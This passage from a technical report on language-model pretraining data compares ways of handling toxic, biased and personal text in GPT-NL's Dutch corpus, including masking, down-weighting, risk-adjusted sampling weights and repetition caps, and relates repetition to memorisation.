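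The researchers tested the method, called SLUNG, on a one-billion-parameter model near the end of its pretraining. They replaced about 5% of its last 4 billion tokens with Reddit documents that had failed a toxicity filter. Models trained with either version of SLUNG produced clearly less toxic text than a model trained in the ordinary way on the same documents, and they were better at recognising toxic comments. These advantages remained after instruction tuning. Training only on the harmless sentences did not improve recognition, so the improvement depended on including the toxic ones.

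Masking is safer than the penalised loss when the classifier makes mistakes, because a false alarm only wastes a token. With the penalised loss, a false alarm trains the model against harmless text, and this loss made the model worse at predicting ordinary Reddit posts than masking did. Blanking out the tokens works better than either for dangerous knowledge. In Rathi and Radford's largest models, an attacker needed about four times as much text to restore the missing knowledge after blanking as after masking.

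Of the 212 million tokens in the Reddit documents, 97 million were in sentences that the classifier rated clearly harmless and 34 million in sentences that it rated definitely toxic. Removing the documents would have discarded nearly three harmless tokens for each toxic one. SLUNG would suit an archive for the same reason, provided a classifier can find the offensive passages in old spelling and scanned print. No known experiment has tested it on historical text. Wang and colleagues applied it only near the end of pretraining. Rathi and Radford masked tokens throughout pretraining, but to suppress medical knowledge rather than toxic language.

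### The case for and against down-weighting

Apart from labelling the source, all these treatments rely on a classifier to find harmful text. Down-weighting does not, and this is its best argument. It reduces the model's exposure to everything in the source, including polite contempt, stray addresses and slurs that no modern word list contains. The two approaches are easy to compare:

share of harmful readings avoided by down-weighting = 1 − (new repetitions / old repetitions)

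share of harmful readings avoided by removal = share of harmful text that the classifier finds

Repeating the data four times instead of seven avoids 43% of the model's exposures to harmful text. That is more than the 29% of toxic pages HateBERT detected in Mendu and colleagues' test, but less than the 78% it detected after further training.

The cost is the argument against it. Suppose that 1% of the 1.7 billion tokens in GPT-NL's Dutch archives are harmful and that half of what a classifier flags is a false alarm. With seven repetitions as the starting point, the figures are:

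| Treatment | Harmful tokens avoided | Harmless tokens lost |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the archives four times | 51 million | 5,049 million |
| Remove flagged text, finding 29% of the harm | 35 million | 35 million |
| Remove flagged text, finding 78% of the harm | 93 million | 93 million |

Down-weighting cuts 99 harmless tokens for each harmful one. With an archive, the model trains less on the history that the developer kept the archive for, and may see some facts too rarely to learn them. If the harm is a planted behaviour or a widespread attitude, the model may still see it often enough to learn it. Down-weighting is also the only one of the four treatments whose effect on outputs is still inferred rather than measured.

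Down-weighting makes most sense as a second step. GPT-NL's software already removes the harmful language it can detect, so a lower upsampling factor acts on whatever the classifiers missed. Down-weighting takes almost no effort to apply, requires no change to the training software, and can be reversed in the next run. It also leaves some toxic text in the corpus, which Li, Chen and colleagues found can make a model easier to correct after pretraining. It is most justified for leftover personal data, because training on a text fewer times directly reduces memorisation.

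Developers can also down-weight single examples. Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MASCRDM*, do this during instruction tuning with a group of cooperating language models. One model checks each batch for unjustified bias in nine categories, such as race, age and disability, and allows, down-weights or rewrites each example. Down-weighting multiplies an example's loss by a number between 0 and 1, so a weight of 0.5 makes it count half as much. Zhang and colleagues report less bias with reasonable performance, but their system also monitors and adjusts the model's internal components, so the result does not isolate the effect of the weights. Having a language model read every example is affordable for a small tuning set but very expensive for a trillion tokens of pretraining text.

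### A decision table

The table below separates harm that a developer can locate in particular documents from harm spread throughout a source. A source is replaceable if other text could teach the model the same things. The advice on dangerous knowledge has the best support because it is based on full pretraining runs. The advice on toxic language is based on smaller experiments. The advice on bias is the least certain, since the best evidence for adding balancing text comes from very small models.

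GPT-NL's archives contain toxic language and bias throughout, and no other source can replace them. For such sources, the table suggests keeping the original wording, labelling each document with its publication and year, and masking the offensive passages that a classifier finds. Repeating the documents fewer times in training would then limit the harm from passages the classifier misses. No one has tested this combination in an experiment.

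| Harm | Where it is | Replaceable source | Irreplaceable source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous knowledge | Particular documents | Remove the documents | Remove the documents |
| Dangerous knowledge | Throughout | Drop the source | Blank out the hazardous tokens |
| Personal data | Particular documents | Remove the documents | Delete the details and repeat those documents less |
| Personal data | Throughout | Drop the source | Delete the details and down-weight the source |
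| Toxic language | Particular documents | Remove or down-weight the documents | Mask the toxic passages |
| Toxic language | Throughout | Down-weight the source | Mask what a classifier finds, label the source and down-weight it |
| Bias | Particular documents | Down-weight the documents and add balancing text | Label the documents and add balancing text |
| Bias | Throughout | Use a more balanced source | Label the source and add balancing text |

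## Turning token targets and risk levels into sampling weights

A developer who down-weights a source has to decide by how much. One approach is to set initial weights with a rule based on the size of each source, then adjust them for risk. The initial rule matters for safety because some common rules repeat small sources more than large ones, and the small sources may be the risky ones.

An invented example shows how the rules differ. A developer has 15 billion tokens of government documents, of which 0.1% are harmful, 5 billion tokens of magazines, of which 0.5% are harmful, and 5 billion tokens of forum posts, of which 4% are harmful. The target is 75 billion training tokens. For any set of weights, the harmful share of the mixture is:

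harmful share = sum over all sources of (sampling weight × harmful-text rate)

### Rules based on size

The simplest rule makes each weight proportional to the size of the source. If *n*ᵢ is the number of tokens in source *i*, its weight is:

*w*ᵢ = *n*ᵢ / (sum of all *n*ⱼ)

Every source then has the same upsampling factor. The example has 25 billion tokens and a target of 75 billion, so the model trains on all of it three times, and 0.96% of the training data is harmful.

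Proportional weights work badly when sources differ greatly in size. In mC4, a multilingual web corpus, English has over 92,000 times as much text as Yoruba, so a model trained in proportion to size would hardly ever see Yoruba. Temperature sampling reduces such gaps by raising each size to a power below 1:

*w*ᵢ = *n*ᵢ^(1/τ) / (sum of all *n*ⱼ^(1/τ))

The temperature τ controls how even the weights are. At τ = 1 they are proportional to size, and as τ grows they approach equality. Among multilingual models, τ was 1.43 for mBERT and XLM-E, 2 for XLM, and 3.33 for XLM-R and mT5. A τ of 3.33 raises each size to the power 0.3.

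The weakness of temperature sampling is that it has no limit on repetition. Chung, Constant and colleagues (2023), in *UniMax*, calculated that with τ = 3.33 and a budget of a trillion tokens, a model would read the smallest languages in mC4 more than 100 times. They warned that this wastes training and increases the risk of overfitting and of memorising private text. Their alternative, also called UniMax, makes the shares as even as possible without repeating any source more than *N* times:

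1. Sort the sources from smallest to largest.
2. Divide the remaining token budget equally among the remaining sources.
3. If the smallest remaining source would need more than *N* repetitions to fill its share, give it exactly *N* repetitions. Otherwise, give it the equal share.
4. Subtract those tokens from the budget and go on to the next source.

In the example, an equal share would be 25 billion tokens, but with a cap of four repetitions, the forum and the magazines can each supply only 20 billion. The remaining 35 billion come from the government documents, which are used 2.3 times.

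| Rule | Government documents | Magazines | Forum | Harmful share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional to size | 3.0× | 3.0× | 3.0× | 0.96% |
| Temperature, τ = 3.33 | 2.1× | 4.4× | 4.4× | 1.37% |
| UniMax, cap of 4 | 2.3× | 4.0× | 4.0× | 1.25% |

Temperature sampling and UniMax make this mixture more harmful than proportional sampling does, because they take weight from the largest source, which is also the safest. If the forum were the largest source, they would make the mixture less harmful. Neither rule accounts for what the text contains, so a developer who uses one should calculate the harmful share before adjusting for risk.

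UniMax can also produce weights that break its cap on repetition, because its last step rescales them to sum to 1. With a cap of 2 in the example, the sources can supply only 50 billion tokens. The rescaled weights look valid, but training for 75 billion tokens with them goes through every source three times. A developer should therefore check that the cap multiplied by the total size of the sources is at least the target.

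Chung and colleagues tested the rules on models of up to 13 billion parameters. UniMax did better on average than temperature sampling in question answering and translation at all three model sizes. English made up 47.7% of the training text under proportional sampling and about 1% under UniMax, yet English question answering was only about 1% better with proportional sampling. With τ = 3.33, the smallest of the three models showed no obvious overfitting on Yoruba, but the largest clearly did. A repetition rate that looks harmless in a small test model may therefore be too high for the final one.

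Chung and colleagues also used an early form of down-weighting by risk when they trained their final models. The original mC4 removed every page that contained a word on a list of bad words. Chung and colleagues kept a random 0.1% of those pages, an upsampling factor of about 0.001, so that the models would have some exposure to each word. They thought this would help with tasks such as detecting toxicity. They did not report a test of how this down-weighting affected harmful output.

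### How the rules compared in 2024

*Data, Data Everywhere* (Parmar, Prabhumoye and colleagues at Nvidia, 2024) tested several ways of weighting the same 1.2 trillion or so tokens of English text, using models of 8 billion parameters trained on 300 billion tokens. It compared UniMax with DoReMi, which uses a small model to learn the weights, and with weights chosen by hand according to perceived quality, the usual practice for English at the time. The table gives average accuracy on six tests of language and common sense, and on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge where guessing scores 25%.

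| Method | Six-test average | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Weights chosen by hand | 65.9% | 27.2% |
| UniMax, at most 1 pass | 67.1% | 28.3% |
| UniMax, at most 2 passes | 66.5% | 28.0% |
| UniMax, at most 4 passes | 66.6% | 26.6% |
| DoReMi | 65.6% | 26.9% |

UniMax with a single pass did best on both measures. Parmar and colleagues advised developers to choose the lowest cap that makes sense for their data. But they had four times as much English text as they needed, so they could set a low cap without running short. GPT-NL had far too little Dutch text to follow that advice.

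The best rule also depended on the kind of data. UniMax was slightly better than a temperature-like rule for multilingual text, but slightly worse for code. Parmar and colleagues suggest that learning one programming language helped little with another, so giving more weight to rare languages brought less benefit. They did not train a model on the DoReMi mixture, which put more than 80% of the code weight on Markdown, a format for plain documents.

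They also tried weighting web text by its content, which is closer to weighting by risk. They trained classifiers to label each page by quality, toxicity, subject and type of text, such as news or blog. They then grouped pages from five Common Crawl releases by one of these labels and treated each group as a source. They divided each release separately in the "fine-grained" version and pooled the releases first in the "grouped" version. Each model had 2 billion parameters and trained on 165 billion tokens.

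| Label used to group the pages | Fine-grained | Grouped |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.8% | 56.8% |
| Quality | 57.9% | 57.2% |
| Subject | 57.3% | 57.5% |
| Type of text | 56.7% | 57.3% |
| Toxicity | 53.6% | 55.0% |

Grouping by toxicity was the only approach that lowered accuracy in both versions. Parmar and colleagues set the group weights with UniMax and a cap of two passes, which gives small groups more than their natural share. Because most web pages are unlikely to be toxic, this would have increased the weight of the toxic ones, so the experiment did not test whether down-weighting toxic text makes a model less capable. The losses were concentrated in two tests. In the fine-grained version, accuracy fell from 58.9% to 46.2% on choosing a sensible ending for a passage and from 54.1% to 46.1% on predicting a passage's last word, but it rose slightly on simple science questions.

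Another of their experiments gives better evidence on moving towards safer text. They selected web pages that resembled a chosen set of examples. The model's average accuracy was 55.6% when the examples were pages of high quality and low toxicity, 55.4% when they were books and Wikipedia articles, and 54.9% without selection. The gains are small, but selecting less toxic text did not reduce accuracy. Parmar and colleagues did not measure the toxicity of any model's outputs, so none of these results shows whether the weights made a model safer.

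Their quality labels also depended partly on toxicity. They told the human annotators to mark any page with toxic, profane or pornographic content as low quality, however well written it was. A developer who multiplies a quality weight by a risk weight could therefore penalise the same passage twice.

### From whole sources to quality tiers

Developers have since started to repeat some parts of a source more than others. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of open language models, compares two ways of using a limited supply of web text. Flat filtering keeps the best pages and repeats them all equally, while quality-aware upsampling sorts pages by quality level and repeats the better ones more often. Quality-aware upsampling did better at every repetition rate the developers tried. They combined it with separate topic weights, so the final plan sets a token count for each combination of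 topic and quality.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes a recent use of this approach. The model's developers divided web text into twenty quality tiers and used a curve to set each tier's repetition rate. Their classifier therefore had to rank pages reliably over its whole range of scores, not just separate good pages from bad ones.

*Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that the best number of repetitions varied widely between domains, so no single curve suits every kind of text. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) reports that loosening the quality filter works better than repeating a very small set of the best text.

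A developer could build a similar curve for risk, with fewer repetitions for each more harmful tier. A mixed archive would then not need a single risk level. But the curve would require a classifier that ranks text accurately across the whole range of harm, and the classifiers described earlier often flag harmless text. Until classifiers improve, weights for whole sources or large parts of them are easier to check by hand.

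### Adding risk to the weights

The simplest way to include risk is to give each source a multiplier *m*: 1 for low risk, and less for higher risk. If the starting rule is proportional to size, the calculation is:

upsampling factor of source *i* = *k* × *m*ᵢ

*k* = target tokens / (sum over all sources of *m*ⱼ × *n*ⱼ)

The developer chooses the constant *k* so that the total equals the target. With temperature sampling, the developer multiplies each weight by *m* and rescales the weights to sum to 1. With UniMax, the natural equivalent is to give each source its own repetition cap, lower for riskier sources.

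Suppose the developer gives the government documents a multiplier of 1, the magazines 0.5 and the forum 0.25. Then:

*k* = 75 / (1 × 15 + 0.5 × 5 + 0.25 × 5) = 75 / 18.75 = 4

The upsampling factors are therefore 4, 2 and 1, and the sources supply 60, 10 and 5 billion tokens. Of these, 0.06, 0.05 and 0.2 billion are harmful, a total of 0.31 billion, or 0.41% of the mixture. Reading everything three times gave 0.96%, so the multipliers cut the harmful text by more than half. The table compares the multipliers with some alternatives.

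| Treatment | Government documents | Magazines | Forum | Harmful share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same factor for every source | 3.0× | 3.0× | 3.0× | 0.96% |
| Multipliers of 1, 0.5 and 0.25 | 4.0× | 2.0× | 1.0× | 0.41% |
| Multipliers of 1, 0.2 and 0.025 | 4.7× | 0.9× | 0.1× | 0.16% |
| Multipliers of 1 and 0.5, forum dropped | 4.3× | 2.1× | 0 | 0.16% |
| Forum dropped, cap of 4 | 4.0× | 3.0× | 0 | 0.18% |

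Dropping the forum reduces the harmful share much further than the moderate multipliers do, so a developer who can do without its text has little reason to keep it. The multipliers in the third row, which are inversely proportional to the harmful-text rates, reduce the harmful share as much as dropping the forum does while keeping about a ninth of its text. That might be useful if the forum is the only source of a dialect, although the model would see very little text in that dialect.

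Almost all the benefit of the moderate multipliers comes from the forum. If the developer trains on the forum once and the other two sources 3.5 times each, the harmful share is 0.45%. Cutting the magazines to two passes lowers it only to 0.41%. Reducing the magazines from three passes to two removes 199 harmless tokens for each harmful one, while reducing the forum from three to one removes 24. It makes sense to rate the worst sources carefully and leave moderately risky ones alone unless they have some other problem, such as personal data.

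Each cut also increases repetition of the other sources, including any personal data left in the safer ones. A repetition cap can cancel part of the risk adjustment. If the developer drops the forum and allows at most four repetitions, the government documents can supply only 60 billion tokens, so the magazines must supply 15 billion. The model then trains on the magazines three times, as it would have without a risk multiplier.

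A label such as "high risk" does not say whether the multiplier should be 0.5 or 0.05. When the developer has measured the harmful-text rates, it is better to choose an acceptable harmful share and work backwards:

weight of the risky source = (acceptable share − rate of the other sources) / (rate of the risky source − rate of the other sources)

The government documents and magazines together are 0.2% harmful if both are repeated equally. To keep the harmful share of the mixture at 0.5%, the forum's weight must be (0.5 − 0.2) / (4 − 0.2), or about 0.08. That is 5.9 billion tokens, or about 1.2 passes through the forum. The developer can use this calculation to explain the weight, but still has to judge what harmful share is acceptable. The calculation also works only for harms that grow with their share of the text, which excludes planted behaviours.

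### When the sources are only part of the corpus

The three sources may fill only part of a larger corpus. If the weight of the group as a whole stays the same, the effect of reweighting within it is:

change in the corpus's harmful share = group's share of the corpus × change in the group's harmful share

Suppose the 75 billion tokens are a quarter of a 300-billion-token corpus. The multipliers lower the harmful share of the group by 0.55 percentage points, but the harmful share of the corpus by only 0.14. If 0.5% of the other 225 billion tokens are harmful, the corpus's harmful share falls from 0.62% to 0.48%, a reduction of about a fifth. Dropping the forum brings it to 0.41%.

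Based on Li, Chen and colleagues' slopes for 4chan text, a reduction of 0.14 percentage points would lower a base model's toxicity scores by only about 0.1 and 0.2 points out of 100. To lower them further, the developer would have to reweight the rest of the corpus as well, or reduce the weight of the whole group.

### GPT-NL's targets and upsampling factors

GPT-NL's pretraining had three main stages, which the project calls epochs, and a final annealing phase. An epoch could include the same text several times. De Oliveira Filho and colleagues published the targets and upsampling factors in December 2025. The target for the main stages was 50% English, 25% Dutch, 15% code and 10% other languages. The first stage had these proportions, with Dutch text supplying a quarter of it.

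The team sorted the data into buckets by language, quality label and whether the data arrived before or during training. They gave each dataset a single quality label, based on the reputation and origin of the source, how recent it was, and technical problems such as scanning errors. They then combined the low and medium labels into one group. They do not list harmful language or personal data among their criteria.

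The Dutch factor for the first epoch follows from the target, which was a quarter of the epoch's 559.56 billion training tokens, or 139.89 billion. The team had 21.1 billion Dutch tokens and set aside 2% to test the model, which left 20.7 billion. Dividing 139.89 by 20.7 gives the published factor of 6.75. The team applied it to both the high-quality Dutch group and the low- and medium-quality one.

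| Group | Epoch 1 | Epochs 2 and 3, each | All three epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Dutch, high quality | 6.75× | 1× | 8.75× |
| Original Dutch, low and medium quality | 6.75× | 1× | 8.75× |
| New Dutch, high quality | – | 2.74× | 5.48× |
| New Dutch, low and medium quality | – | 2.74× | 5.48× |
| English, high quality | 1.37× | 1.32× | 4.01× |
| English, low and medium quality | 1.37× | 1.32× | 4.01× |
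| Other languages | 1.18× | 1.14× | 3.46× |

The last column adds up the published factors. Quality made no difference in the main epochs, as the team intended. Arrival date made a large difference, since the model read newly added Dutch text 37% fewer times than Dutch text that was there from the start. The factor for code fell from 1 to 0.36 because a change in filtering had nearly tripled the supply. Dutch made up 22.4% of the second and third epochs, a little below the target.

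Quality was supposed to matter only in the annealing phase. De Oliveira Filho and colleagues write that this phase used only high-quality text, with a target of 35% Dutch, 40% English, 20% code and 5% other languages. That would exclude the Noord-Hollands Archief and the Nationaal Archief, which were both labelled low quality because of scanning errors. The Nationaal Archief's material, which includes records of the Dutch East India Company, had an error rate of about 8%.

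The published totals for annealing do not match this plan. Dutch makes up 73.20 billion of the 379.07 billion tokens, or about 19% instead of 35%, and English makes up 70%. The table of upsampling factors does not resolve the mismatch, because its annealing columns only repeat the figures for the second and third epochs, including those for low-quality text.

One possible explanation is that the published Dutch and English totals wrongly include low- and medium-quality text. The totals for code and other languages, 31.71 and 7.93 billion tokens, are 20% and 5% of about 158.6 billion, their planned shares of a smaller annealing phase. High-quality sources hold about 76% of the project's Dutch text and 24% of its English text. Counting only those fractions of the published totals gives 55.5 billion Dutch and 63.4 billion English tokens, which are 35% and 40% of 158.6 billion, as planned.

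The team may also have trained on that text during annealing, but the length of the phase makes this less likely. At the batch settings the report lists, the 12,448 annealing steps would cover about 108 billion tokens, which is closer to 159 billion than to 379 billion but matches neither. If 159 billion is correct, the model trained on a total of about 429 billion Dutch tokens instead of the published 447 billion.

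### Comparing the factors with the stated safeguard

Van Oort and colleagues say the risk analysis is one of the main things that determine how much GPT-NL upsamples a dataset, but there is no sign of this in the published factors. Risk level is not among the properties that define the groups, and the two Dutch quality groups have the same factor in every main epoch. The sampling software draws files of about one gigabyte from each group to reach the language targets, and the documentation includes no separate factors for individual datasets.

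The documented procedure would give a high-risk and a low-risk dataset in the same group the same expected number of repetitions. The team may still have considered risk. They could have rejected the riskiest datasets before sampling began, which is the other purpose of the risk analysis, changed the lists of files by hand, or meant the safeguard partly as a plan for later models.

Risk might also have influenced the quality labels, since the risk analysis lists low quality as a possible harm. If so, excluding low-quality text from annealing would act as a weak form of the safeguard. High-quality Dutch text had an annealing factor of about 1.2, assuming the smaller phase is correct. An archive present from the start but left out of annealing would therefore have been read 8.75 times, only 12% less than the roughly 10 times for a high-quality source. For data that arrived later, the reduction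 would be 18%. Arrival date made a larger difference than either of these.

For personal data, the quality labels could work against the safeguard. National and regional newspapers are labelled high quality, so they remained in the annealing phase, late in training, when Wei, Godbole and colleagues found more memorisation. De Oliveira Filho and colleagues also note that the team might not have run personal-data detection on every dataset. Any newspaper dataset that wasn't checked should have had a lower factor, especially in annealing, but the groups provide no way to assign one.

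The team could have applied the safeguard with only a small increase in the factor for other Dutch text. If the four Dutch archives' 1.7 billion tokens were all available in the first epoch, halving the archives' factor relative to other Dutch text would have set it at 3.5. The rest of the Dutch text would then have needed a factor of 7.0 instead of 6.75 to reach the same target.

Neither the corpus paper nor the metadata guide that GPT-NL published in 2026 gives sampling weights for individual datasets. In June 2026, GPT-NL's page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, listed four datasets but no public models, so outsiders could not test the model's output there.

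The team could probably count how many times the model read each collection and compare those counts with the risk levels. The project's software saved a list of the files used in each phase and tagged every document with the name of its original dataset, and combining these records would give the counts.

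## How often low-risk text can be repeated

With a fixed token target, cutting a risky source means repeating safer text more, especially in a language with as little text as Dutch. The model learns less from each further pass and becomes more likely to reproduce the text word for word. A cap on repetition limits both effects.

### What a repeated token is worth

Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained more than 400 models to measure how repetition affects learning. Up to about four passes cost very little. A model with 8.7 billion parameters that read 44 billion tokens four times had only 0.5% more prediction error on unseen text than one that read 178 billion tokens once. The researchers summarised their results in a scaling law that converts repeated text into an equivalent amount of fresh text:

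effective tokens = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R / R*))

*U* is the number of unique tokens, *R* is the number of repeats after the first pass, and *R** is a constant, which they measured at about 15. The formula gives these values:

| Passes | Equivalent passes of fresh text | Average value of a repeated token |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.0 | 0.97 |
| 4 | 3.7 | 0.91 |
| 8.75 | 7.1 | 0.78 |
| 16 | 10.5 | 0.63 |

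The total never exceeds 16 times the unique tokens, however often the model reads the text. The formula also implies that another pass never does harm, which is wrong. In *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, Chai and Xiong (2026) compared many of their repeated runs with a single pass over the same text, and about a quarter of those runs ended up worse than the single pass.

Chai and Xiong trained models of 23 to 361 million parameters on web text for up to 16 passes. For each run, they worked out how much fresh text would have given the same result:

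value of a repeated token = (equivalent fresh tokens − unique tokens) / repeated tokens

A second pass was worth 0.87 to 1.02 of a fresh one. The average value of a repeated token then fell to a half after a number of passes that depended on the length of training:

passes at half value ≈ 2.7 × (training tokens / parameters)^0.24

That is four or five passes at 20 tokens per parameter and about ten at 300. GPT-NL had roughly 60 to 75 tokens per parameter, which gives between seven and eight passes. Under the 2023 law, a repeated token at that point is still worth about 0.8 of a new one, much more than under the newer estimate.

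The formula may be too pessimistic for GPT-NL, whose model is about 70 times larger than the largest one used to derive the formula. GPT-NL used weight decay, a common technique that keeps parameters small and reduces the harm from repetition, but Chai and Xiong trained without it. The formula also assumes that the developer repeats the whole corpus equally. When Chai and Xiong repeated only part of it, the harm was about a quarter of what their results for full repetition implied. Researchers also disagree about how the value of repeated tokens changes with the number of tokens per parameter. Chai and Xiong cite work by Qin and colleagues, who inferred that the value falls as that number rises.

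When the supply of text is fixed, the best number of passes over it depends on model size. On the same billion tokens, it fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to about four for one with 2 billion.

Repeating each block of text several times in a row was also far worse than making repeated passes through the whole corpus. More predictable text could be repeated fewer times before the model got worse. After 16 passes, a model trained on code was clearly worse than at its best point, while one trained on books was not. Van Oort and colleagues note that many Dutch court rulings and official announcements share section titles and stock phrases, so these collections may lose their value after fewer passes than newspapers do.

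### A scarce source in a long run

Zhou, Alazraki and colleagues (2026), in *Repetition Mismatch*, mixed a scarce source, 117 million tokens of selected Wikipedia articles, with web text that never ran out. As training grew longer, the best share of Wikipedia text in the mixture shrank. For a model with 1.17 billion parameters, the best share was 85 percentage points lower in the full run than in one a sixteenth as long. They tested the models only on Wikipedia text, so there was a limit to how often the articles were worth repeating even for performance on similar text.

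A fixed target such as 25% Dutch could therefore suit a short training run but be too high for a long one. The comparison is imperfect because Wikipedia and the web text were both in English. English web text can teach a model much of what it needs to predict an English encyclopedia, but less of what it needs to predict Dutch.

### GPT-NL and Olmo 3

Before the annealing phase, GPT-NL trained its model on the original Dutch text 8.75 times and on later additions about 5.5 times. Published token counts show that the original high-quality group grew from 14.6 to 20.9 billion tokens after the first epoch, so about 6 billion of its tokens were probably added late and used only twice.

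The developers of Olmo 3 kept every type of text to a maximum of roughly four to seven passes. For web pages, they set a maximum upsampling factor of seven after experiments. An example curve in *Olmo 3* discards the worst 40% of pages and repeats the best 5% seven times. Dividing the tokens in their training mixture by the tokens available gives the average for other sources:

| Model | Text | Passes |
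|---|---|---|
| GPT-NL | Dutch, present from the start | 8.75 |
| GPT-NL | Dutch, added later | 5.5 |
| GPT-NL | English | 4.0 |
| Olmo 3 | Best web pages, example curve | 7 |
| Olmo 3 | Mathematical web pages | 4.5 |
| Olmo 3 | Code | 3.0 |
| Olmo 3 | Scientific papers from arXiv | 2.4 |
| Olmo 3 | All web pages, average | 0.6 |

GPT-NL's model was therefore trained on its oldest Dutch text more times than Olmo 3's developers allowed for their best web pages. The true gap may be larger, because two sources in GPT-NL's corpus, the municipal council documents and a collection of government documents called Woogle, may still share some texts. Both were used from the start, so the model would have been trained on any document in both 17.5 times before annealing. Olmo 3's developers first removed duplicates across their whole web collection, cutting it from 38.7 to 9.7 billion documents, so their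 factors are close to the number of times the model was trained on each page.

### How recall grows with repetition

Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, gave models the beginning of passages from their training data and checked whether they produced the next 50 tokens exactly. The share of passages that the models completed followed a simple pattern:

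share recited ≈ a + b × log(copies in the training data)

Each doubling of the number of copies added about the same number of percentage points. A tenfold increase in model size added 19 points. The largest model completed 33% of passages after 50 tokens of context and 65% after 450. These percentages are far higher than for ordinary text because the researchers chose many heavily duplicated passages. Models did reproduce text with only a few copies, but rarely.

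Von Arx and Dieudonné (2026), in *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining*, controlled the number of copies directly by inserting book excerpts between one and 128 times in the training data of a 3-billion-parameter model. With ordinary training, recall was very low when there were few copies, then rose with diminishing returns as copies were added. Across all the excerpts, the model gave the exact next 32 tokens a probability of at least 0.1% in only about 1% of tests. Passages at the start of an excerpt were much easier to extract than passages chosen at random.

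*Position* (2025), an essay on privacy in language models, argues that text seen fewer than four times in training poses no significant privacy or copyright risk. Even if that is right, it does not cover most of GPT-NL's Dutch text, which the model was trained on more than five times. Dutch text may also be more likely to be memorised than English text. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) cites a study which found that, among similar languages, models tend to memorise more from those with less data.

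Much of what models recite is harmless, such as the standard opening of a court ruling. According to *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect* (2024), recited text is largely website boilerplate, religious texts, software licences and legal language. An overall recall rate can therefore overstate the danger, so developers need to test recall of names, addresses and distinctive passages separately.

### Why the risk rating depends on the weight

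A collection can be low-risk for toxic language at any weight but high-risk for personal data at a large weight. For example, repeating council minutes that contain almost no abuse lowers the harmful share of the mixture. But if the minutes include a resident's letter with an address that the software missed, each extra pass makes the model more likely to memorise the address.

The relevant number for recall is:

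times the model reads a passage = upsampling factor × copies of the passage

When trained on 100 billion tokens, Wei, Godbole and colleagues' larger model began to copy passages word for word at 16 repetitions. A letter that appears in both council minutes and Woogle would have been repeated more than 16 times before annealing. This threshold is only a rough guide for GPT-NL, because its much larger corpus should reduce memorisation while its larger model should increase it.

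Models can memorize polite official text when they see it repeatedly, as happened with TildeOpen, a multilingual European model. Its developers gave it the first half of each of 965 training documents and compared its continuations with the originals. Most were quite different, but *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) attributes some of the similar ones to repeated exposure to European legal and medical texts in the EuroLex and EMA collections. A rater looking for insults would have little reason to mark either collection as risky.

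The copyright concern is with repeating well-written, distinctive text such as news. GPT-NL's publishers licensed their articles for training, but that doesn't necessarily allow a model to reproduce whole articles for users. Repetition also weakens the project's legal position. Van Oort and colleagues say a model might be a derivative work, partly because models can memorise parts of their training data, and training on an article more often strengthens that argument.

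A developer should therefore rate recall after calculating the weights. If the planned number of passes makes a source too risky, the developer can lower that source's cap and recalculate the weights. For example, if a passage appears twice in a source and the model should read it at most eight times, the upsampling factor can be no higher than four.

Changing the training loss can also reduce recall. Apertus, an open multilingual model, was trained with Goldfish loss, which skips selected tokens so that the model never learns to predict a complete passage. *Apertus* (2025) reports no word-for-word memorisation of test passages repeated up to 128 times, in models of 8 and 70 billion parameters. This result is strong for copied text but less reassuring for personal data, because a model can reveal someone's address without reproducing the sentence that contained it.

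### When the cap binds

GPT-NL could not have met its target of 25% Dutch text if it had limited that text to four passes before annealing. The team eventually had about 60 billion Dutch training tokens, so four passes would have supplied 239 billion, or 15% of the 1.6 trillion tokens in the main epochs. The target required 400 billion, which would have taken 6.7 passes even if all the text had arrived before training began.

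**Accepting a smaller Dutch share** needs no new Dutch text, but the model may write worse Dutch and know less about the Netherlands. The remaining 161 billion tokens would have to be mostly code, because GPT-NL's English text had already reached four passes. Muennighoff and colleagues found that adding Python code could be as useful as doubling the supply of text, even on tests of ordinary language. They tested this with English, so the benefit for Dutch is uncertain. The team could instead keep the 25% share and stop after about 956 billion tokens, but it would lose 40% of the main training.

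The team could add translated or synthetic text to close the gap. At four passes over the data, it would need another 40 billion Dutch tokens, more than the whole Dutch part of the public corpus. About a fifth of that part is already translated or synthetic, including 6.2 billion tokens of YouTube transcripts machine-translated from English and Spanish, and 1.3 billion tokens of sentences made from facts in Wikidata, an open database. The team excluded private individuals from the Wikidata text and had a language model rephrase the sentences, but van Oort and colleagues say the result still falls short of human writing.

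Translation preserves the risks of the original and adds errors. De Oliveira Filho and colleagues published a sample transcript of a cryptocurrency video that directs viewers to a paid investment group. Translating English text already in the corpus would be less useful than it looks, because it would repeat the same facts and personal details in another language.

GPT-NL's corpus also includes about 48 billion tokens in other languages, mainly German and Danish. Van Oort and colleagues chose them because moderate amounts of text in similar languages can help a model learn a language that has little data. This text can improve the model's grammar and general knowledge, but it teaches few Dutch idioms and little about Dutch institutions. About 31 billion of the tokens come from German public-domain texts, which have their own scanning errors and outdated attitudes. The project names harmful-language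 classifiers only for Dutch and English, so it is unclear how well they would screen this material.

The team could readmit some riskier text. Web pages would add recent events and everyday language, which the public corpus lacks, but also more abuse and personal data. For example, the team could add 40 billion tokens of Dutch web text and train on it four times. If 4% of it were toxic, about the share that Mendu and colleagues found in FineWeb, this would add 6.4 billion toxic tokens, or 0.4% of the main training data. Li, Chen and colleagues' slopes predict that a base model's toxicity scores would rise by only about 0.3 and 0.6 points out of 100. The team could then reach its Dutch target with four passes instead of 6.7, which would reduce the risk of the model recalling any of the other Dutch text.

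For GPT-NL, licences are a bigger obstacle to this than toxicity is. The team searched seven Common Crawl releases and found 2.8 billion Dutch tokens with some sign of an open licence. Even if all the licences had been valid, four passes over the text would have supplied 11 billion tokens, about 7% of the shortfall.

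## Tuning the mixture with small models

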